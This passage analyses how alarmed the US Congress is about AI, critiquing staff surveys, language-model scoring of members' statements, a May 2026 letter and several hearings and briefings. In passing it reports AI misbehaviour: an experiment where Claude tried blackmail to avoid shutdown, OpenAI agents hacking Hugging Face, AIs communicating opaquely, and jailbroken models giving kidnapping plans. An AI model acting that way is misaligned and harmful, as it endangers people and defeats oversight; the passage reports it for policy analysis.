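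Punchbowl News' undated article *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* begins by saying that "most lawmakers" want this, "according to our recent Canvass survey of top Hill staffers". The survey did not question lawmakers themselves. If LSG asked aides what their members wanted, the headline fairly summarizes the answers but should have said that aides gave them on lawmakers' behalf. If LSG asked for the aides' own views, the headline wrongly attributes those views to lawmakers.

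### The Canvass in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, LSG was asking about narrower AI bills. Its November survey covered preemption (a federal law overriding state AI rules) and limits on semiconductor exports, which matter to people concerned about an AI race because training the best AI systems requires advanced chips. In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), the AI item was a "federal AI framework".

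| Edition | What aides thought likely to pass | All | Democratic offices | Republican offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI regulation, in 2023 | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| February 2024 | AI regulation, in 2024 | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| November 2025 | Preemption of state AI rules, in 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| November 2025 | Semiconductor export limits, in 2026 | 23% | 15% | 30% |
| April 2026 | Federal AI framework, in this Congress | 11% | 5% | 18% |

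The wording changed nearly every time, so this table can't be read as a history of rising and falling interest in AI. Democratic aides were slightly more optimistic than Republican aides about "AI regulation" in 2023 and 2024, but Republican aides were much more optimistic about the later proposals for preemption and a federal framework, most likely because those proposals were mostly Republican. President Trump had told his administration to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that would override them, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes.

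This makes the later figures an even worse measure of alarm than the earlier ones. An aide who expected preemption to pass might have expected Congress to weaken the rules on AI. In April, 43 percent of aides expected online protections for children to pass, about four times as many as expected the AI framework to pass. This doesn't show that they considered social media four times as dangerous as AI.

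The April edition also came before the summer's break-ins by AI models and Coxon's resignation in September, so it cannot show whether those events changed aides' minds.

### Capitol Pulse and the average of two parties

Capitol Pulse, a survey of congressional aides by the organisation CNCT, has asked more directly about AI policy. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57 percent of the aides who responded wanted a combination of federal and state rules, and 37 percent wanted federal rules only. Another 3 percent wanted state rules only, and 3 percent wanted rules made by presidential order. Support for the combination was almost identical among Republican aides (57.5 percent) and Democratic aides (57 percent).

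Responses to those four options add up to 100 percent, so aides who wanted no rules apparently had no option to choose. The question also doesn't measure fear well. An aide who was terrified of superintelligence might choose federal rules because companies couldn't escape them by moving to another state, while an aide who wanted to leave the companies alone might choose them to get rid of California's laws.

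HillFaith does not give the number of respondents or the response rate. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, still applied the result to congressional staff in general when it reposted the survey in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). It wrote that 57 percent of "House and Senate staffers" held this view, and called the survey a glimpse into the preferences of "the 12,000 aides" on Capitol Hill.

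Capitol Pulse also produced the 86 percent figure for government regulation of AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* explains that this is the average of 77 percent among aides working for Republicans and 96 percent among those working for Democrats. The average equals the share of all respondents only if the same number of aides from each party replied.

If 300 Democratic aides and 100 Republican aides had answered, 365 of the 400 (91 percent) would have wanted government regulation. With 100 Democrats and 300 Republicans, the share would have been 82 percent. The plain average of the two parties' shares is about 86 percent in both cases, because it does not account for the size of each group.

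Averaging the two parties' results can be reasonable, because Congress is close to evenly divided and a survey that happened to reach three Democrats for every Republican would otherwise look too Democratic. But the average describes a hypothetical Congress with equal numbers of each, and HillFaith presents it as the view of "all responding staffers". The single figure also hides the more interesting result that nearly a quarter of Republican aides preferred private industry, compared with only 4 percent of Democratic aides.

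Other figures in the same article are hard to reconcile. Among aides over 30, 88 percent chose the government, as did 94 percent of younger aides. If every respondent belonged to one of those groups, the overall share would be at least 88 percent. Given the party figures, at least 58 percent of respondents would then have to work in Democratic offices. Alternatively, some respondents may not have given their age, or one of the figures may be wrong. CNCT could settle this by publishing the number of respondents in each group.

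### Larger samples

Penta Group, a consulting firm, showed that larger samples are possible by surveying 2,060 people across Congress, the administration and the federal agencies, as reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). That is 24 times as many as answered the Canvass in November 2025. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with about 11 points for the Canvass.

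Penta's published results are about AI use. Six in ten respondents used AI at least once a day, and 27 percent said that it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Sixty-nine percent of Republicans used it daily, compared with 57 percent of Democrats, while 5 percent of Republicans and 13 percent of Democrats did not use it in their daily work. These figures are not a reliable measure of alarm. Some of the most alarmed people in Washington probably use AI every day, and although some people avoid it because they think it is dangerous, others find it unreliable or work in an office that restricts it.

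The size of the sample also doesn't show that it was representative. Axios gives no response rate or breakdown by institution, and describes the respondents as "policymakers and senior staff". In its newsletter the next day, Axios called the same 2,060 people "senior staffers". Readers can't tell whether any members of Congress took part, or how many respondents worked on security. Still, Penta has shown that a pollster can get answers from about 2,000 people in and around the federal government, and it could presumably have asked them what they feared.

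None of the published results from the Canvass, Capitol Pulse or Penta described here ranks AI against other security threats, such as China, Russia, terrorism or a pandemic. Aides do answer ranking questions. In February 2024, for example, LSG gave them a list of 19 issues, which did not include AI, and asked which three would matter most to voters. Immigration came first with 67 percent, and "national security/foreign policy" got 7 percent.

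LSG has also asked aides directly about their members' fears. In the same survey, 83 percent said that their member was concerned that Ukraine might fall to Russia if American funding did not continue, and 56 percent said "very concerned". In April 2025, 71 percent said that their member was concerned about President Trump's new tariffs, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025). These figures can't be ranked against the 63 percent for AI, because being "concerned" about a war is different from thinking a bill is "important", and the answers come from different years. But LSG could ask about concern over AI by changing a few words in its Ukraine question.

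### Measuring change

The best example of tracking officials' views over time comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, using the same questions both times. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022.

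Over that year, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37 to 22 percent. Random sampling error on a change between two samples of this size would be about 6 points, so the 20-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Most of that increase came from Republicans, whose support rose from 43 to 68 percent, while support among Democrats rose from 75 to 84 percent.

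Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that something other than ChatGPT might have caused the change. Their study still shows how quickly officials can become more pessimistic about AI, which a survey that changed its wording each year could not have shown.

The local officials' fears were mostly different from those of defence planners. Eighty-three percent expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69 percent expected more misinformation over the same period. They were less sure about questions closer to national security, with about a quarter answering "don't know" when asked about AI's effect on international conflicts or on the chance of a war between great powers.

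Fifty-seven percent of the local officials also thought it unlikely that they would have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make them. Federal officials who work on AI every day may have firmer opinions. But if congressional aides' opinions shifted even half as much in the summer of 2026 as local officials' did after ChatGPT's release, answers collected that April would have been about 10 points out of date by the autumn.

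## Counting and scoring what members of Congress say in public

Public statements can show which members of Congress are alarmed about AI, which anonymous polls of aides can't do. Each statement comes with a name and usually a date, and a researcher can collect them for all 535 voting members without anyone's cooperation. One such search in January 2026 found about 20 members who took AGI seriously. Another, in November, found 162 members of the incoming Congress who took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Many members had spoken up in between, but the eightfold difference doesn't measure how much alarm grew, because the two searches also used different criteria and covered partly different groups of members.

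### From quotation to score

A researcher starts by gathering what each member has said about AI in speeches, interviews, press releases and social media posts, and recording when and where they said it. This now takes much less work than it used to. An aide to Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, built a program that went through 114,647 posts, most of them by House members and journalists, in about six weeks, as Mesa reports in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (2026).

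Before reading the statements, the researcher should write down separate categories for concern about misuse, the AI race and loss of control. Nancy Mace, a House Republican, has said that if the United States falls behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She scores high on the AI race and gives no sign of concern about the other two.

A person or a language model then reads each member's statements and gives a score in every category. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models to place individual tweets on a political scale and averaged the answers to get a position for each US senator. This was generally more accurate than older software trained on large sets of labelled texts.

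Someone also has to check the scores, ideally by rescoring a random sample without seeing the first results. The sample should include members who scored low, because checking only the high scorers will reveal members wrongly scored as alarmed but not the alarmed members whom the first scorer missed.

The last decision is whether to count silent members as unalarmed, leave them out, or treat their views as unknown. This choice can change the result more than all the scoring does.

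### The January 2026 count

*What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) used two language models to score members of Congress on their statements about AI. zroe1 posted it on 16 January 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic. The project cost a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's statements, and GPT-4o then scored each member on how "AGI-pilled" they were (how seriously they took the prospect of AGI), how concerned they were about existential risk (a threat to humanity as a whole), and how focused they were on competition with China.

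Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, the author judged "roughly 20" of the others to be AGI-pilled. The list has 21 names, each with a short description of what that member feared, and can be sorted by those descriptions.

| Author's description of the member | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI safety | 2 | 8 | 1 | 11 |
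| Somewhat or "maybe" concerned about AI safety | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Concerned only or mostly about losing to China | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |

A third of the members on the list were therefore worried mainly about losing a race, like Karen Doyle, the hypothetical defence official. The list is evidence that 11 members, or 14 at most, fear losing control of AI, not 20.

Even 11 may be too high. The quotation for Josh Hawley, a Republican senator in the top row, is "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." That sounds more like an objection to using technology to remake human beings than a warning that machines will escape control. In the bottom row, Eric Burlison, a House Republican, says AI is likely to be one of the century's most consequential technologies, and many people who have never thought about AGI would agree. Both men may have said more elsewhere,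 and readers can check the file the author released, which has further quotations for every member.

Twenty members are 4 percent of the 535 in Congress. Leaving out the 151 silent members raises the share to 5 percent (20 of 384). If all 151 privately agreed with the 20, the share would be 32 percent (171 of 535). Using 21 names instead of 20 changes none of these rounded figures.

But 32 percent is not a true upper limit, because it assumes that the other 364 members do not take AGI seriously. Many of them may have been talking about something else, such as faked election videos, without expressing any opinion on AGI. If their views are also unknown, the share could be anywhere from 4 percent to nearly 100 percent. The January count is good evidence that few members had spoken publicly about AGI by then, but it provides hardly any evidence about what the rest of Congress believed.

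### How scores go wrong

*What Washington Says About AGI* describes its scores as noisy but containing much more signal than noise. One precaution was to average the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probability. If the model had a 60 percent chance of answering 90 and a 40 percent chance of answering 30, the member would get 66 instead of 90 or 30.

Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. If a model classifies "an existential threat to American workers" as a statement about human extinction, it will probably do so every time.

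Small error rates also matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. If 364 members with quotations do not take AGI seriously, and the model scores 97 percent of them correctly, it will still put about 11 of them on the list by mistake, which is more than half of a list of 20. A person could catch these mistakes by reading the quotations for everyone on the list, which takes an afternoon. The author checked many quotations against their sources and found only one minor error, so it is unlikely that many were invented. The author also spot-checked some of the scores, but whether a quotation shows a belief in AGI is a matter of judgement, as with Burlison.

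The China scale has a different problem, which is that it measures how much of a member's attention goes to China rather than how afraid the member is. A member who never mentioned China scored 0, one who cited China among other motives scored 50, and one whose only motive was serious concern about the race with China scored 100. A senator who was equally terrified of losing to China and of bioweapons would get about 50, while a senator who was fairly worried about China and had no other thoughts on AI could get 100.

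It also can't distinguish between different worries about China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a close reading of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes Chris Coons, a Democrat, on the need for AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". He was worried about the political values that Chinese AI would spread, which is a different concern from losing a war over Taiwan.

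Another researcher could get different results by changing the model or the instructions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses that term for cases where such choices lead to a false conclusion, intentionally or not. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites research in which 100 very differently worded prompts produced much the same measurements, but argues that changing the structure of the decision a model has to make can matter. It also argues that agreement with human scorers is necessary but not sufficient. A person and a model could agree that a speech sounds alarmed and both be wrong about whether the senator who gave it is alarmed.

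Scoring works best when the results can be checked against an independent measure. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker had Claude rate the ideology of bills and speeches for about $30 and found that the ratings correlated well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure that political scientists calculate from members' votes. There is no comparable voting record for belief in AGI, so the January scores can't be checked this way.

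Some of the quotations were also old. Dan Crenshaw, a House Republican, was on the list because of a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. By 2026, Crenshaw could have become more worried or stopped thinking about the subject. If a count includes anyone who has ever made an alarming statement, it can't fall while membership stays the same, even if members lose interest, which they seldom announce. Counting only statements from the past year would solve this, but would leave more members with no statement to count.

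### Differences between the parties

*What Washington Says About AGI* plotted the scores against ratings of members' ideology and found no party divide over AGI, which fits the even split of 10 Republicans and 10 Democrats on the list. The parties did differ in which risks concerned them. Most of the members with the highest scores for concern about existential risk were Democrats, although the rest of that plot looked mostly like noise. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus exclusively on China.

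The author also thought that moderates might be less worried about existential risk than members at either extreme. One reader suggested that this could be an illusion, because Congress has so few moderates that most of its worried members will come from the two ends of the scale even if ideology has no effect on worry. Comparing the share of moderates who are worried with the share of other members who are worried would test this, which looking at the positions of dots on a chart would not.

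A journalist who sorted members by hand found a much wider gap between the parties. In about June 2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* used members' statements and proposed bills to classify 256 of them as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical, compared with less than 15 percent of the Republicans. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive.

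These results are compatible with the January count, because "critical" covers much more than fear of advanced AI. A member could be labelled critical for objecting to threats to privacy or defending states' right to regulate. Democrats told the journalist about job losses, the cost of data centres and what chatbots say to children. A Republican who wanted faster permits for data centres because he was terrified of China would have counted as positive.

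The journalist found too little material to classify 279 members, or 52 percent of Congress, whereas Claude had found too little for 151 (28 percent) five months earlier. The journalist probably wanted stronger evidence before assigning a label, or Claude searched more widely, since members are unlikely to have become quieter about AI in those months. A "silent" member is therefore one whose statements a particular researcher did not find or did not consider sufficient.

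The journalist then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Anxious Democratic press aides called to say that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of that category. If the total stayed at about 134 Democrats, the critical share fell from about 69 percent to about 60 percent.

Dave Min, a California Democrat, warned at a roundtable that the effects of AI could lead to "a revolution". After NOTUS emailed his office, the office sent a statement that praised AI's "exciting" innovation before mentioning challenges, and NOTUS reclassified him as mixed. It is hard to tell which statement is closer to what he thinks. The second was a considered reply to a direct question, but it went to a journalist who was about to print a label next to his name. Asking offices to correct their scores produces more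 public statements, which may be no closer to what members think.

### The November 2026 count

Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, graded the members of the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Forty-two of the 100 senators and 120 of the 435 representatives, 30 percent of all members, got an A or a B for statements that took catastrophic risk seriously. As in January, Claude did the first round of scoring. Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades by hand but checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable.

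A large part of the rise since January was probably real, though differences between the two counts may explain some of it. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters article, reported in September that a growing number of lawmakers were calling for new rules. But a member can take catastrophic risk seriously without expecting AGI. For example, they may worry that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic. Amram also collected posts from X, and some of the people graded in November were not yet in Congress in January. Applying Amram's grades to statements made before 16 January by members who served in both Congresses would show how much of the change came from events in 2026.

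The grades also cover only part of what it means to be alarmed. Senator Chris Van Hollen, whom Amram considers a strong A, wrote that "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." This shows that he thinks the danger is real and already here, but not whether he ranks it above climate change or a war with Russia.

Amram mentions a similar tracker, DConAI, and has proposed merging the two. Somebody should compare their grades before that happens, because a merger would end the separate scoring. If the two projects have graded the same senator differently, the gap shows how much the grades depend on who gives them.

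### The May 2026 letter

Signatures on a joint letter are easier to count than opinions, because the text is the same for everyone and nobody has to score it. On 13 May 2026, a group of House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, about AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws. Axios reported 32 signatories that day, but the final letter has 35 (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats who signed make up 8 percent of the House.

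The signatories worry most that AI will find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. They cite Anthropic's report that more than 99 percent of the flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview were still unfixed in early April. They also warn that general-purpose models may gain new abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research, and in AI research. They expect China to try to copy or steal the most capable systems, and want to preserve American leadership in AI.

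These concerns are mostly about misuse and partly about racing. The letter doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or AI acting outside human control. The closest the signatories come is asking officials to watch for models that can help develop their own successors, since this could leave the government and industry less time to respond.

The letter was probably easier to sign because the members write that agencies must be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". People who expect superintelligence by 2030 and people who think it is a fantasy can both agree with that. The wording is sensible if the goal is to get signatures from both parties, but it means a signature reveals very little about the signer's expectations.

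Signing the letter also does not imply support for strict regulation. Most of its requests are for plans, coordination and voluntary arrangements with AI companies. Vince Fong, a California Republican, signed it but told NOTUS a few weeks later that more regulation now would "stifle innovation".

Only five of the 35 signatories were on the January list: Bill Foster, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Nathaniel Moran. Nine other House members on the list did not sign, including all five whom the author had described as worried only or mostly about China. They may have refused, or nobody may have asked them. A missing signature is even harder to interpret than a missing quotation, because a letter is open for signature only briefly and usually circulates among people the organisers know.

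Bob Latta, who led the letter, deserves more weight in a count than the 34 members who joined it. His office had to settle on seven detailed requests and find supporters, whereas another office could have signed after a short conversation. The signatories asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45. An office that followed up on those deadlines would give better evidence of concern than it did by signing.

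### Why members say more or less than they believe

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in 1974 that much of what members of Congress do can be explained as an effort to win re-election. One way they do this is position-taking, which means publicly expressing views that voters or other supporters will like. The statement itself can win support whether or not any action follows, so a member who isn't alarmed about AI can still benefit from sounding alarmed.

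By 2026, politicians who could speak about AI stood to gain credibility with voters and their own party, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. Mesa writes that Democrats leaned on scepticism about AI to win the midterms. A reader of *What Washington Says About AGI* who had recently started working in politics warned that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using some flaw in each bill as an excuse.

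Other pressures make members sound less worried than they are. In September, the program written by Jeffries's aide recommended that he not echo Coxon's concerns, because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so this isn't evidence that he held anything back. But a human strategist might give the same kind of advice, and a member who took it would look unconcerned in every count described here.

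Fear of ridicule probably keeps some members quiet too, though this is hard to document. Beyer, a House Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, has complained that some people in the industry dismiss the danger with "Blah. That's not real." Colleagues who know less about the technology may be less willing than he was to risk that reaction, because they would struggle to answer a follow-up question.

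Many members have also never had an occasion to speak about advanced AI. Krishnamoorthi's quotation on the January list comes from one hearing of the House committee on competition with China, which Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat on the list, asked a witness about superintelligence at the same hearing. If they had sat on the agriculture committee, they might have held the same beliefs but still been among the 151.

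Aides have long drafted members' speeches and press releases, and by August 2026 they were using chatbots to help (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Decker ran the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, through AI-detection software. The software flagged a quarter of the documents from the most recent three months studied as AI-generated. A researcher could end up using one language model to measure the alarm in a text that another wrote. For now this is a minor problem for floor speeches, the statements that matter most. AI had largely written only about 3 percent of them, compared with 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", a part of the Record that members often fill with congratulations and tributes.

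Sorting the statements by their intended purpose would help. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) did this for 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 newsletters by members of Congress. The messages date from 2009 to 2022, before most of the debate about advanced AI, but the same method could separate a member's appeals to supporters from explanations of policy.

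Researchers can also measure how much of a politician's speech is about AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) did this across 33 parliaments and found that AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. For an individual member of Congress, this share would be a rough guide to how much of a priority AI is, which a list of alarming quotations can't provide. If a senator has said one frightening sentence about AI and given 300 speeches about farming, it is fairly clear that farming is the higher priority.

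The most convincing statements are those that did nothing for the speaker's career. Republicans who warned about AI in 2026 were going against a president who generally opposed strict regulation, so their warnings are stronger evidence of belief than similar ones from Democrats. Early statements are also useful because they could win very few votes at the time. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the January list, said in a 2007 speech that engineered intelligence was a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons.

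## What hearings, briefings and demonstrations show

At a hearing or briefing, several members of Congress hear the same evidence at once, so observers can compare how they react. News reports and transcripts of four public sessions on AI between June 2025 and September 2026 record remarks by 32 members. Nine of them expressed fear of AI acting outside human control, which is 28 percent of the 32 and less than 2 percent of Congress. Some members sounded more frightened after closed demonstrations, but they talked mostly about terrorists and hackers, and usually to reporters on the way out.

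### How a hearing comes about

The chair of a committee or subcommittee chooses the subject and date of a hearing. Staff invite the witnesses, and the minority party can usually pick at least one. Members decide whether to attend. Those who do can question the witnesses for about five minutes each, often using questions that aides have prepared, and can send more questions in writing afterwards.

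Holding a hearing is some evidence of the chair's priorities, because the chair could have used the time for something else. Josh Hawley chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, and few people would have complained if he had left AI to another panel. His decision to hold a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September 2026 is therefore good evidence that the subject matters to him, but it doesn't show the priorities of senators who came because they sit on his subcommittee.

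An absence is even harder to interpret, because committees often meet at the same time. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, had to leave its June 2025 hearing on AI early for another hearing.

A committee's calendar gives some idea of how AI ranks against other subjects. Of the ten most recent entries in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Hearings*, which run from July 2025 to September 2026, only one has AI in its title. The others cover subjects such as medicines, cars, minerals, online scams and Taiwan. But calendars are slow to reflect events. On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon's resignation, the committee met to discuss import controls, a subject it had presumably chosen before he resigned.

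### The June 2025 hearing

The House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on 25 June 2025 titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members present, eight from each party. Fourteen spoke, and four of those voiced concern about losing control of AI.

- Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" and said that no AI should be released until people know it is safe.
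- Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told him not to worry. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".
- Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with.
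- Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, said that AI would soon do its own research, sometimes in ways people can't control. He agreed with a witness that this was a critical red line.

The committee had 24 members in June 2026, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. If it was the same size a year earlier, these four were 17 percent of the committee. They were 29 percent of the members who spoke and 0.7 percent of Congress.

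Other members used similar language to express a different fear. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, said the first country to build superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else, so he wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". This is weak evidence of widespread alarm about losing control of AI, partly because Johnson was guessing at what his colleagues felt. He also changed the emphasis of the testimony. One witness, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, had warned that any nation developing superintelligence might bring on a crisis. Johnson restated this as a crisis that could follow if the United States lost the race, and concluded, "We have got to win."

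Even the four members who worried about control spent little time on it. Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran left the subject until the end of their questioning, and only Dunn began with it. Tokuda started with budget cuts at two federal agencies, ran out of time and had to ask for written answers about superintelligence. How a member divides five minutes of questioning roughly indicates what that member thinks is important, although some people save their best question for last.

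Accounts of the hearing differed widely. Transformer took it as a sign that Washington was starting to take AGI seriously, but admitted this might be wishful thinking. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* emphasised the need to dominate China. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, went through the hearing member by member and found some excellent questions, but judged that most of the talk was about winning. The transcript supports thezvi's reading. Someone who saw only the most striking quotations would overestimate how much of the 100 minutes was about losing control of AI.

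### Three sessions in 2026

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes what eight members said. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was concerned that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a Republican, asked about AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran.

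Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The article's headline mentions "fears of 'destruction'", but the article quotes no other member using the word. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire", but did not say what would have caused it. John McGuire, a Republican, worried that AI might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. That is a fear of AI disobeying people, but it could easily lead to demands for more obedient weapons instead of slower AI development. Eric Burlison, another Republican, compared AI in factories to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI companies.

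The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 11 June 2026 was about the race with China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, said that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI. Unlike most statements at these sessions, his explicitly ranks AI against other issues. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes competition with China as "front and centre" and reports support from both parties for keeping the American lead.

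Hawley's hearing in September focused instead on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many such incidents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could not clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, replied "Minus 12 months", meaning that this had already happened a year earlier.

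Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) adds that Democrat Richard Blumenthal urged support for a bill to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised competition with China, while fellow Republican Ashley Moody talked about fraud and harm to children. Democrat Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could help China.

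| Session | Members with remarks on record | Republicans / Democrats | Voiced loss-of-control concern | Share of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House select committee, June 2025 | 14 | 7 / 7 | 4 | 0.7% |
| House Oversight roundtable, April 2026 | 8 | 4 / 4 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Senate Banking Committee, June 2026 | 2 | 2 / 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Senate subcommittee, September 2026 | 8 | 4 / 4 | 4 | 0.7% |
| All | 32 | 17 / 15 | 9 | 1.7% |

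The first row comes from a full transcript. The others come from news articles, which may leave out members who said nothing striking. The two quotations from the Banking Committee are far too few to show what its members think.

The four senators in the September row (Hawley, Kim, Gallego and Blumenthal) are included under a generous definition of alarm, because they were worried about AI agents that hack computers without permission. If the test were a stated belief that AI could wipe out humanity, none of them would clearly qualify based on that day's evidence.

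Four of the 17 Republicans and five of the 15 Democrats voiced concern about losing control of AI, so the concern was not confined to one party. These numbers are too small to compare the parties.

### How witnesses affect what members say

Three of the four members who raised loss of control in June 2025 were responding at least partly to the witnesses. Tokuda cited Beall's testimony, Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter, and Moran agreed with Beall about the red line. Krishnamoorthi, the fourth, brought up rogue AI before any witness spoke. If the witnesses had been three experts on microchips, he would probably still have shown his film clip, but the other three members might not have raised loss of control.

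The same committee held its next AI hearing, on China's theft of American AI, on the day of the Oversight roundtable. *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China’s Campaign* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) lists witnesses from two think tanks and a policy organisation, and none from an AI company. A member who was afraid of losing control of AI would have had less reason to mention it there than at the roundtable. Counting only the hearing would make the House look more worried about China that day than counting only the roundtable would.

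Witnesses have less influence over what members conclude. Three of Hawley's five witnesses worked on the danger of AI escaping human control. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening. He called this "a recipe for disaster" and recommended cutting the share of computing power that leading companies use for AI research from about half to perhaps 10 percent.

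Ernst still opposed a pause after this testimony, arguing that China would not pause too. Gallego, at the same hearing, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The witnesses had raised the issue of rogue AI, but the senators disagreed about what to do, mostly in ways that were familiar before the hearing.

### Closed briefings and demonstrations

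In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on what their new models could do in cybersecurity and what this meant for infrastructure such as power and water systems. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quotes a committee aide calling the briefings "proactive engagement" and Anthropic describing its own as part of "ongoing engagement" with congressional staff. It also reports that the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, praised partnerships between industry and government. These comments show that the committee was paying attention, but not how worried the staff were after the briefings.

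Reactions to a demonstration the same month were much stronger. To show how terrorists could use AI, researchers from a centre run by the Department of Homeland Security let House members try "jailbroken" models, which no longer had the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that Garbarino asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. August Pfluger called the experience "really scary". Andy Ogles told reporters that it was "rather frightening" and that Congress was "light years behind".

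The organisers had invited every member of the House, but Nickel and Axios quote only four who attended, all Republicans. Members could be quoted only if they attended and spoke to a reporter. Those who were unimpressed had less reason to speak to reporters, and reporters had less reason to quote them.

The four were also reacting to a demonstration of misuse. A model that plans a kidnapping on request is doing what its user wants, so their fear is not evidence that they worried about AI disobeying people. A fast answer can also frighten people without helping a criminal much. A fair test of the added danger would compare the model's plan with what the same person could have found with a search engine.

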